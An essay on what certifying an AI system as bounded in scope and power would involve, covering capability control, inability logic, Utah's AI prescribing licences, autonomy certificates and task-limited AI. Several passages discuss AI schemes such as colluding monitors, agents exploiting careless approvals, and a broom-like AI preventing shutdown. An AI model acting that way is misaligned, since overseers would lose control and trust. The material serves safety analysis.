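# What it would mean to certify an AI system as bounded in scope and power

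## What a certificate of boundedness would state

An AI system is bounded if there are limits on what it can reach, what resources it can use and what it can do, and those limits hold whatever the system is trying to do. This differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. A certificate of boundedness would be a statement by an identified issuer that a named system, in a named setting, stays within a stated limit. It would include the evidence and the period of validity. Researchers have proposed many ways to build such limits, from penalties on large side effects to software that checks every action before it takes effect. Certifying any of them would first require deciding exactly what the certificate would state.

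Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers by reading invoices, matching them to orders and instructing the bank. The company worries that the agent might send its cash reserves to an outside account. An engineer could offer a claim of alignment, that the agent has no harmful goals because it has been trained to pursue the goal of paying genuine invoices. The engineer could also offer a claim of boundedness, that the agent could not move the reserves even if it tried, because the bank caps the agent's transfers at €20,000 a day and accepts only forty listed suppliers as payees.

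The two require different evidence. To check the first, someone has to find out what the agent is pursuing, including in situations no test has covered. To check the second, someone has to read the bank's mandate and look for other routes to the money, such as a persuasive email the agent might write to the finance director. That isn't trivial either, but it doesn't require knowing the agent's goals.

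Alignment and boundedness can each hold without the other. If the agent turned out to want the reserves, the bank's cap would still stand, so the agent would be misaligned but bounded. An honest agent with the password to every account would be aligned but unbounded, and it could still do damage by mistake, for example by misreading a decimal point and paying a supplier a hundred times what it is owed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that some kinds of dangerous behaviour need no malevolence, and that anyone who predicts such behaviour from a particular system needs evidence about its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), capabilities, opportunities and safeguards. Alignment concerns the policy, while boundedness concerns the other three.

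### Capability control and motivation selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts the ways a developer could keep control of an AI far more capable than any human into two classes. Motivation selection methods, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* defines them, influence what the AI wants to do, while capability control methods restrict what it can do. Bostrom listed four motivation selection methods: writing down the goals or rules directly, giving the system modest aims, having it work out the right values by some procedure, and enhancing a mind that already has acceptable motives.

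*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the book, describes methods of capability control. Boxing minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities, for instance by withholding information. With tripwires, the developers test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some set limit. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest.

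Incentive methods fit badly with boundedness as defined above. A reward for good behaviour restrains only a system that wants the reward, so the limit still depends on the system's goals. Boxing and stunting are closer to what a certificate would need, but both have well-known difficulties. An AI with no contact with the world is useless, so every box has openings. A system weak enough to be harmless may be too weak to be worth running, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little information. John Danaher, summarizing the book in 2014 for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), explains that Bostrom thinks the controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

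*Superintelligence 13* also objects that capability control may work only temporarily, because a less careful developer could build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one. The summary also replies that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Whichever is right, a certificate covers only the system it names, not systems built by other developers.

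Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), drew nearly the same distinction, with "limitation" as the counterpart of alignment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across most domains.) An AI whose task can be finished may need only limited material and cognitive powers, and it is better for such a system never to search for dangerous options than to search and reject them. Yudkowsky saw two obstacles. Greater power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to counter the incentive to acquire it in every part of the system. A general intelligence also does not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers cannot simply give it different levels of ability in each.

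Two of the proposals that Yudkowsky discusses are hybrids of alignment and limitation. A "taskish" AI would only want or try to do a bounded amount, at every level of its internal organization. A low-impact AI has a penalty on large effects, and if the penalty works, the AI doesn't want to carry out larger-scale plans. Both proposals limit the AI through what it wants, so if training fails to instil the want, the limit fails too. An issuer would therefore need evidence about the AI's goals to certify a hybrid, but not to certify a pure limit.

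Yudkowsky has also argued against relying on limits at all. *Omni Test* (2016) considers what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could directly choose any outcome. If the result would be catastrophic, then only the AI's weakness prevents a catastrophe, and its programmers should have written something else. Similarly, NASA's engineers would not accept a program that made a rocket explode whenever four planets lined up, however rare the alignment. Part of the argument is that it is hard to be very confident of any upper bound on an advanced agent's power. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, would still serve as a second line of defence.

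The argument is strongest for systems much more capable than their overseers. It is weaker for the payment agent, whose transfers a bank can cap without any theory of the agent's mind. It also sets a standard at least as hard to certify as a limit, since someone would have to show that the agent's goals stay safe at unlimited power. Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes a spectrum from motivation control to option control. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith expects AI safety to keep relying on a mixture. A certificate of boundedness sits at the option-control end of the spectrum because it has to hold even for the worst motives.

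### Does not, will not, may not, cannot

People often conflate four claims about the payment agent and the reserves. "The agent *does not* move them" describes its record, and two years of logs would support it. "It *will not* move them" is a prediction that the agent is disposed to decline if given the chance. "It *may not* move them" states a rule, perhaps in a contract or in the company's instructions, and agents can break rules. "It *cannot* move them" means that no action open to the agent would move them. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) also separates inability from actual conduct and from prohibition. Its example is a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter and not merely unwilling.

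It is easy to mistake a claim that a system will not do something for a claim that it cannot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two arguments for a limit on capability. In the first, the system could cause serious harm but controls restrict it. The paper's example of this argument includes the claims that nobody will modify the system to remove the restriction and that nobody will steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the second, the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which is a far stronger claim. Yet the paper's second category also includes training that makes a model refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. A model that refuses still has the ability, so this is a case of "will not", and further training or a clever prompt may make the model comply.

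### The parts of a certificate

A claim that a system "cannot" do something is incomplete unless it also states which tools the system has, how long the claim holds and who vouches for it. A complete certificate has seven parts, which for the payment agent might read as follows.

| Part | For the payment agent |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the agent, with its invoice reader, email account and stored notes |
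| Setting | The company's own network, with the bank's present mandate in force |
| Bounded quantity | Money that leaves the company through the agent's actions, by any route |
| Limit | €20,000 a day |
| Confidence | Less than one chance in 10,000 of a breach during the certificate's term |
| Duration | Six months, or until the software, the tools or the mandate changes |
| Issuer | An outside auditor with access to the code and the bank's records |

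The certificate would first identify the whole system, because the model is only part of it. A language model alone is a mathematical function that takes in text and scores each possible next word fragment. Developers add software that turns the scores into text, then add tools, memory and a loop that lets the model act on its own output. These additions let the system do things the model alone could not, while a monitor that blocks certain actions removes some of those abilities. The company would therefore learn little about the agent it has bought from a certificate that covered only the model.

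The setting matters just as much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past industrial disasters, argues that only a complete assembly of people and machines in a context of use can be safe, and that claims about a component outside that context are "merely technical artifice". It adds that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly, which is a problem for an issuer, who has to draw it somewhere. The payment agent's email account is part of the system, but the finance director who reads the emails is part of the setting, and the route to the reserves may involve both.

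Limiting an AI's output channel does not by itself limit its effects. An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, has a narrow channel. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concludes that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people may be manipulated by the answers or come to depend on them. If the company cares about money, an issuer who certified "text output only" would have measured the wrong quantity.

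A certificate can express confidence as a safety claim or as a probability. A safety claim in the sense of *Unsafe at any AUC* covers every foreseen state of the system and its environment, under stated assumptions, and the aim is to eliminate losses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) instead works through an example in which harms without human malice must have a probability below 1 in 20,000. It allows 1 in 40,000 for harm by mistake and the same for harm by scheming, meaning that the AI covertly pursues aims of its own. It then splits the scheming branch by route, into harm through the product code that the agent writes and harm through the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. Dividing by motive requires a separate argument for each half. Dividing by route suits boundedness better, because a barrier across a route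 stops the agent whether it is mistaken or scheming. However the probability is divided, it means little without a unit. One in 40,000 per year is a strong assurance, but the same figure per action is a weak one for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

The certificate must expire early if anything in its first two parts changes, which can happen every week with software. As the issuer, the developer would know the system best but also have the most to gain from a favourable finding. Outside review can expose gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that key premises in Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) lacked the support claimed for them.

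### What a group cannot ensure

Wang's logic gives "cannot" an exact meaning. It extends Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s to reason about what groups of agents can bring about. Each agent picks one action, all at the same moment, and the combination determines the outcome. A group can ensure an outcome if it has some joint action that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does. It is unable to ensure the outcome if the others have an answer to every joint action available to it:

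$$C \text{ is unable to ensure } \varphi \iff \forall \sigma_C \; \exists \sigma_{\bar C} : \; o(s, \sigma_C, \sigma_{\bar C}) \not\models \varphi$$

Here *C* is the group, φ is the outcome and *s* is the present situation. σ with subscript *C* is a joint action of the group, and σ with the barred *C* is a joint action of everyone else. The function *o* gives the resulting state, and the crossed-out sign means φ is false in that state.

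The order of the two quantifiers lets the others' action depend on what the group does, so the formula can be true even if no single action by the others works against everything the group might do. Wang illustrates this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player cannot ensure a match, since the second might show the other side, but the second cannot ensure a mismatch either. An overseer who must act without seeing the AI's move is in the second player's position, and may be unable to prevent a breach even if the AI cannot ensure one.

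Now take a vault with two keys, one held by each of two agents. It opens only if both turn their keys at once.

| | Agent 2 turns | Agent 2 holds still |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 turns** | Vault opens | Vault stays shut |
| **Agent 1 holds still** | Vault stays shut | Vault stays shut |

If a vault opens only when two agents both turn their keys, neither agent can ensure that it opens, because the other may not turn its key. An auditor could therefore truthfully certify each agent as "unable to ensure that the vault opens", even though the pair can ensure it by both turning their keys. Wang uses a game of this form to prove that separate groups may each be unable to ensure an outcome that their union can ensure, so certificates for the individual agents do not cover the pair. A certificate for the pair does cover each agent, because if the pair cannot ensure an outcome, neither member can.

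*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. It represents capabilities as points and adds rules under which several capabilities together yield a new one. A set of capabilities is safe if repeated use of the rules never reaches a forbidden capability. The counterexample needs only three points and one rule, under which the first two points together yield the third, which is forbidden. An agent with only the first capability is safe, and so is an agent with only the second, but the two combined are not. Every subset of a safe set is safe, which matches Wang's valid direction.

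For decades, security researchers have studied attacks that combine harmless-looking privileges, as Spera acknowledges, so the mathematics is no surprise. Its relevance depends on how often AI agents combine capabilities in this way. Spera analysed records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure measures how common the structure is, not how often it leads to danger. Spera's framework also provides a way to check for unsafe combinations. Given a complete list of the rules, a program can quickly compute everything that a particular combination of agents can reach, and an auditor could repeat the check whenever a new agent or tool is added. The difficulty is making the list complete, because one missing rule can make an unsafe combination look safe.

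### Unable to ensure, unable to cause

Another weakness of the two key-holders' certificates is that the vault may still be opened. Agent 1 cannot ensure that outcome, but it can turn its key, and agent 2 might turn the other. Wang says that inability to ensure harm is no complete safety guarantee, since harm may still occur under some combination of actions. Harm can even be likely when an agent cannot ensure it. Suppose the payment agent emails a thousand employees to ask for a password. It cannot ensure that it gets one, because all of them might refuse, but at least one would probably comply, so this inability would be a poor reason to certify the agent.

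A safety certificate needs a stronger claim, that the system is unable to *cause* the harm. On one definition, a system can cause a harm if, for some behaviour of the others that the setting allows, the harm follows when the system acts in a certain way but not when it stays idle. By this test, agents 1 and 2 can each cause the vault to open. The strongest claim is that the outcome is impossible whatever anyone does, and Wang shows that inability amounts to this when the group includes everybody. This claim is too strong for most purposes, since the owner of a vault wants to be able to open it.

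How strong "unable to cause" is in practice depends on the setting. If agent 2's key is in a safe that no agent can access, the setting rules out the dangerous combination and agent 1 can be certified. If the only safeguard is that agent 2 would never turn its key at the wrong moment, agent 1's certificate depends on a claim about agent 2's motives. Carlsmith's essay gives reason to be cautious about such a claim, because copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment and an AI that monitors another may collude with it, even without explicit communication. If two copies of the same model hold the keys, requiring both keys may therefore add little protection over requiring one.

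Wang's logic covers a single round of action and leaves out learning, acquiring resources, and the difference between lacking an ability and not knowing one has it. An agent that works for weeks may be unable to open the vault on Monday but able to order a copy of the second key on Tuesday and collect it on Thursday. The issuer therefore has to ask what the agent could do through a whole sequence of actions, including actions that change what it can do next. No general procedure can answer such questions for arbitrary programs.

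## Licences for a stated scope: prescribing, driving and autonomy certificates

Regulators who license AI systems today write a short list of things a system may do and the conditions under which it may do them, rather than trying to work out everything it could bring about. Utah does this for AI that prescribes drugs, and a United Nations regulation does it for self-driving cars.

### Permission to prescribe acne cream

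In October 2026 Utah authorised the company Nolla Health to let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. Within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

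The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for twelve months. It covers only the services in the company's proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Utah also states in the agreement that it does not endorse the technology. The agreement is therefore less than a certificate, because Utah permits the services without vouching that the system will stay within the permitted scope.

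ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of decreasing physician oversight. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

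These targets are weaker evidence than they may appear. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so an absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The AI first acts alone in the second stage, with about 400 patients. Even if none of them suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (3 in 400) at 95% confidence. That uncertainty may not matter much for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm whoever prescribes them, but it would matter a lot for a drug with a narrow margin of safety. In the third stage, a flawed prescription that leads to no reported side effect or escalation has a 90% chance of escaping review.

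The reviews check how well the AI chooses among the permitted treatments. The list of those treatments limits the harm the AI could do even if it chose as badly as possible, so the list is the part of the licence closest to boundedness. An agreement that forbids other drugs does not by itself prevent the AI from prescribing them. The limit is firmer if the software that sends prescriptions to pharmacies rejects anything off the list, because the AI then cannot prescribe other drugs through that channel. An issuer would need evidence about that software rather than about the AI.

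Neither version limits what the underlying model can do. A general-purpose model that can choose an acne cream could probably also recommend isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A list of permitted prescriptions would not stop the model from describing the drug to a patient in a chat. The list also does not cover harm from what the AI fails to do. If the AI mistakes an early skin cancer on a scan for acne, the cancer will go untreated even though every prescription is on the list.

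Utah's other licences have a similar form. Legion Health's AI may renew psychiatric drugs from a set list, but it may not diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company Doctronic may renew 191 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. A list suits drugs because each has a name and a dose. It would suit some of the state's newer pilots less well, such as the one for pelvic floor therapy care plans described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), because nobody can list every sentence a care plan might contain.

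Even a short list of permitted tasks can allow more than it seems to. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied to a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, partly because it believes that renewing a prescription requires a clinical reassessment. If the board is right, a licence to renew prescriptions also permits the system to judge whether the patient's condition has changed. By November 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

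### Where a car may drive itself

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is intended to work. It can specify the type of road, speed range, weather, time of day and geographic area. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays ready to take over on request. The regulation sets outer limits, and the manufacturer declares a domain within them.

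The regulation confines these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. As adopted in 2020, it also capped their speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited their use to traffic jams on motorways. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. Because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, the higher cap lets a car carry about 4.7 times as much energy into a crash. Speed is a good quantity to bound because limiting it limits the damage a car can do, whatever its software is doing. But a car can still kill someone at 60 km/h, so approval also requires tests of how well the system drives.

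The car has to enforce part of the licence itself. The system must not switch on unless the road and conditions are suitable, and it must ask the driver to take over before it leaves its domain. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself.

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A simple check can often enforce a limit on a system's output, but a limit on the situations in which it works may depend on the system's own judgement. A car can measure its own speed easily and reliably, for example, but to obey a rule against driving in fog, it has to recognise fog with cameras that fog impairs. Similarly, Nolla's AI can refer an unusual case to a physician only if it detects that the case is unusual.

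A driving system also has only a few outputs, chiefly steering, brakes and accelerator, whereas an AI agent with a web browser and an email account has far more. The car industry grades vehicles on six levels, from no automation to full automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt this scale to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, but they treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (roughly, how much effect an agent can have), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. A licence that stated only an agent's autonomy would leave the other three unspecified.

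### The case for safe use

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that it is right to restrict the use of a model even if nobody has restricted its abilities. They contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, with the "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and put checks around it.

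They argue that engineers know exactly how conventional software works and so can vouch for it, but don't know this about a large neural network. Training teaches a language model to suppress harmful outputs but leaves a huge number of rare defects. Tests alone aren't enough, because an engineer also needs to know how a system fails and why it has the properties it needs. A system with a specific purpose is easier to assess because its engineers can identify what might go wrong and how badly, then work out how reliable the safeguards have to be.

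Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to examine the deployed system in its setting, not just the model. They recommend external monitoring, partitions between components, safeguards that differ from one another, and designs that fail safely, such as the automatic stop in a self-driving car.

They also admit that the approach gets harder as AI does more of the work. An agent that can do any task a person does at a computer has no single purpose from which to derive its hazards, and often nobody can specify what a correct result would be. Checking such an agent will probably take another AI, which would have to be more reliable than the first and fail in different ways. Some harms also arise when the system does exactly what its user wants, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

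In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby thought that AGI was remote and that the urgent problem was systems only slightly more powerful than those of the time. That forecast looks doubtful after a year of rapid progress. Their case for external checks doesn't depend on the forecast, but the checks have to withstand more as the model they constrain gets better.

### Certifying the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" for general-purpose agents, which are the hard case for safe use. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels of autonomy correspond to five roles for the user. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the payment agent from the previous section.

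| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | The payment agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work; invokes or approves each action | Suggests a matching order when a clerk opens an invoice |
| L2, collaborator | Can take over the agent's work or hand work back | Shares a batch of invoices with the clerk |
| L3, consultant | Gives detailed feedback and requests changes | Handles the batch, and asks the clerk which suppliers to pay first |
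| L4, approver | Approves consequential actions; can set conditions for asking | Asks only before payments above €5,000 |
| L5, observer | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | Pays everything without asking |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. In their example, a user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The request and the agent's model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and only the division of labour changes. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at L5 it writes the whole report.

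An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. A third party (a government agency, non-profit or company) would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

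A change to the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the procedure, perhaps in a faster form for a minor change. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can manipulate a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need to seek approval.

The proposal identifies an issuer, a system and a setting, as a certificate of boundedness should. But it bounds the system's level of autonomy, which is not a good measure of how much harm the system could do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and note that an agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision. That agent would be at L5 but almost harmless, while an L4 agent with access to a company's bank accounts could do great damage after one careless approval. To bound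 harm, an issuer would have to certify the agent's tools as well as its autonomy level.

Feng and colleagues also worry that users will approve actions without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. They point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to an L5 agent that earns it alone. Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, so a chain of L4 agents, each approved by another agent, could run without any human involvement while every certificate in the chain remained accurate. A certificate meant to guarantee human control would have to state that the approver is a person.

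### Testing for autonomy

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that the third party could use to check the level, in which a person or another AI stands by to help. They reject ordinary benchmarks, which measure how many tasks an agent completes, because autonomy can change while ability stays the same. They also think inspecting the agent's code is not enough, since code alone doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. In an assisted evaluation, the evaluator first sets a threshold for success, *T*, and then proceeds as follows.

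1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, the user begins to approve or reject its actions, as a user would at L4, and records what they do. If the agent still falls short, the user adds the kind of advice typical of L3, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds.
3. The evaluator reads the records and assigns the level that matches the help the user gave when the agent reached *T*.

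An L1 rating takes five rounds. To save effort, the evaluator can start at the level they expect and then move up or down.

Suppose the threshold for the payment agent is 90% of invoices handled correctly. The agent handles 72% correctly alone, 85% when a clerk approves or rejects its actions, and 93% when the clerk also gives advice, so it is at L3. The developer then installs a better model, which handles 94% correctly alone, and the agent moves to L5. Nobody has decided to give it more autonomy, and the company may still want it to ask before every payment. The level rose because the agent became more capable, even though the scheme depends on treating autonomy as separate from capability.

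The evaluation would sometimes rate the agent correctly. If the agent's software blocks each payment until a clerk approves it, and the evaluator leaves that software switched on, the agent will stall in the first round and can't reach L5. The rating can be wrong if the agent asks for approval but carries on when nobody answers, or if none of the test tasks needs approval.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A careless agent that never asks before it pays might make so many errors that it reaches the threshold only when a clerk plans the work and approves every step, so the evaluation would place it at L1. Left alone in a company's accounts department, it would still pay people without asking. A buyer who took L1 to mean "does nothing without the user" would have an agent that behaves as if it were at L5.

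Both mistakes arise because Feng and colleagues switch from one quantity to another. They first propose to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which depends on its design, but their procedure looks for the minimum involvement the agent *needs* to succeed, which depends largely on its ability.

An autonomy case has to show that the agent stays at or below the stated level, and a different test would suit that claim better. The evaluator could give the agent tasks that it can finish only by taking an action that requires approval, then refuse the approval or not reply. The score would be the number of times the agent went ahead anyway, regardless of its success at the tasks. Even a score of zero would support only the claim that the agent will not exceed its level, not that it cannot, unless something outside the model blocked the action.

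### Separate scores for capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives every system separate scores for capability and permission. Capability runs from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. A system at A2 only gives advice. At A3 it acts, but people must be able to approve, reverse or mitigate its actions. At A4 people set goals and constraints in advance and no longer approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

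Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest permission available, so a C4 system can receive at most A4. If they then judge the risk unacceptable, they choose a lower permission. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two systems. One, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, rates C4 but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other, which answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, rates C3 but only gives advice because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

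In these terms, the assisted evaluation measures capability. An agent that passes without help may deserve a C4, but its owner could still hold it to A2. Zheng and colleagues also rate a system as a whole. Each agent in the drilling-data system is at C3, but together the agents can pursue a broader goal and reach C4. This agrees with Wang and Spera's results, which show that limits on separate agents need not limit the group.

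The rule that capability caps permission is harder to defend. It makes sense if the main danger is incompetence, since few companies would let a trainee run a refinery. But many simple devices run safely with nobody watching. A thermostat can barely reason, so it would rate C1 and receive at most A1, the level at which a system acts only when a person calls on it. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap.

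Their evidence is also thin. They report the levels that ExxonMobil assigned, but not whether the systems stayed within them or what went wrong. They justify A3 for the drilling-data system partly because people can reverse its repairs. But they also warn that a bad repair could damage data quality without anyone noticing, in which case no one would know to reverse it.

A single permission for a whole system may be too coarse. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) classifies clinical AI by the particular task and action. Its scale separates actions that a person authorises case by case from actions that the system may take within set bounds. Nolla's AI would move from the first kind to the second at its 101st patient, with no change in its ability. Utah may soon draw a similar line in law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*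 (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that, under a draft of November 2026, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. The weekly and monthly checks in Nolla's later stages would not meet this definition.

Liu and Liu also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a permitted action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. The identity of the model should be one of those conditions. If Nolla installed a more capable model after its 500th patient, the list of creams could stay the same, but the safety record would belong to a system the company no longer used.

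## An agent given tasks that can be finished

Utah's licences limit an AI through rules and software outside it. Designers can also try to limit the job itself, by giving an AI only tasks that come to an end. Yudkowsky calls such a system a task-directed AGI. It carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort, in a limited region of space and by a certain time. Bostrom calls it a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues large, long-term goals on its own. Paying the invoices that arrived this week is a task for a genie, while making a company as prosperous as possible would suit a sovereign, because the company could always become more prosperous.

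Yudkowsky thinks a genie could be safer partly because a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie can also ask its users about an unclear order before or during the task, if it notices the ambiguity. And its users have to describe only one task at a time, which should be easier than describing everything that people value. It still wouldn't be easy, since an AI told to cure cancer has to know that killing the patients doesn't count.

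He concedes that genies create a moral hazard. A genie does what its users order, so they are tempted to misuse it for as long as it runs. With a sovereign, it is mainly the builders who are tempted. Certifying that each task is limited would not remove this hazard, because a user can give a thousand limited orders in a row. If the payment agent could spend €20,000 per task and a clerk could start a new task every minute, the clerk could soon use up the company's reserves.

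### The broom and the cauldron

Specifying a task that ends is surprisingly hard. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because the AI could always make more. The failure is less obvious in Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

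Suppose the broom is an AI that always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, meaning the average score it expects after weighting each outcome by its probability. Mickey gives it this scoring rule:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This looks like a task. It concerns one cauldron and one deadline, and no amount of extra water can score more than 1. But the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera might be faulty or its memory corrupted. When the only scores are 0 and 1, a plan's expected utility is simply its probability of success. A plan with a 99% chance of success is therefore worth 0.99, and a plan with a 99.9% chance is worth 0.999. If ten more buckets would take the broom from the first plan to the second, it will pour them to gain 0.009. After that it might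 install a second camera, or build a wall to keep people away from the cauldron. There can be an endless series of plans, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious and slightly better than the last:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots < 1$$

The gains shrink, but the scoring rule doesn't count effort as a cost, so even a tiny gain justifies any amount of work.

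Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, separates two mistakes in Mickey's program. Mickey left out everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor, and he told the broom to maximize its expected score. The second mistake makes the first much more dangerous. A broom searching for the last fraction of a percent will probably consider plans that wet the floor, which a broom that stopped at 99% might never do.

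Mickey also can't rely on switching the broom off. The broom can't fill the cauldron while it is off, so if it can foresee being switched off, it has a reason to prevent that. Soares considers a modified rule under which the broom scores for being suspended once someone presses a button. The broom then has a reason to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which score is easier to get. If Mickey balances the two scores so that the broom is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, it won't tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It would accept a software update that deleted the button.

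Another obvious fix is to penalize the broom for effort, say by 0.001 per bucket. It would then stop once the next bucket raised its chance of success by less than 0.001. This works only if buckets are a good measure of effort. The broom is still a maximizer, so it will look for plans that avoid the penalty, such as breaking open a water main, which takes no buckets. Penalties on large side effects face the same problem.

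### Good enough

A more promising change is to stop the broom from maximizing. An agent that accepts any option that meets some threshold is a satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Mickey could tell the broom to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carry it out and stop. All plans that pass count as equally good, so the broom has no reason to move further up the series. Arbital tentatively accepts this rule as a genuine task.

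The rule still permits enormous plans, as some made-up probabilities show.

| Plan | Chance of success | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry five buckets | 0.02 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Carry twenty buckets | 0.97 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Carry twenty buckets, then check and top up | 0.99 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Flood the workshop | 0.9999 | Chooses | Accepts |

A certificate of boundedness needs a limit on effort, but the satisficer's threshold of 0.95 sets only a minimum for success. A plan that floods the workshop meets the threshold. So does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 pm, because the scoring rule ignores everything after the deadline.

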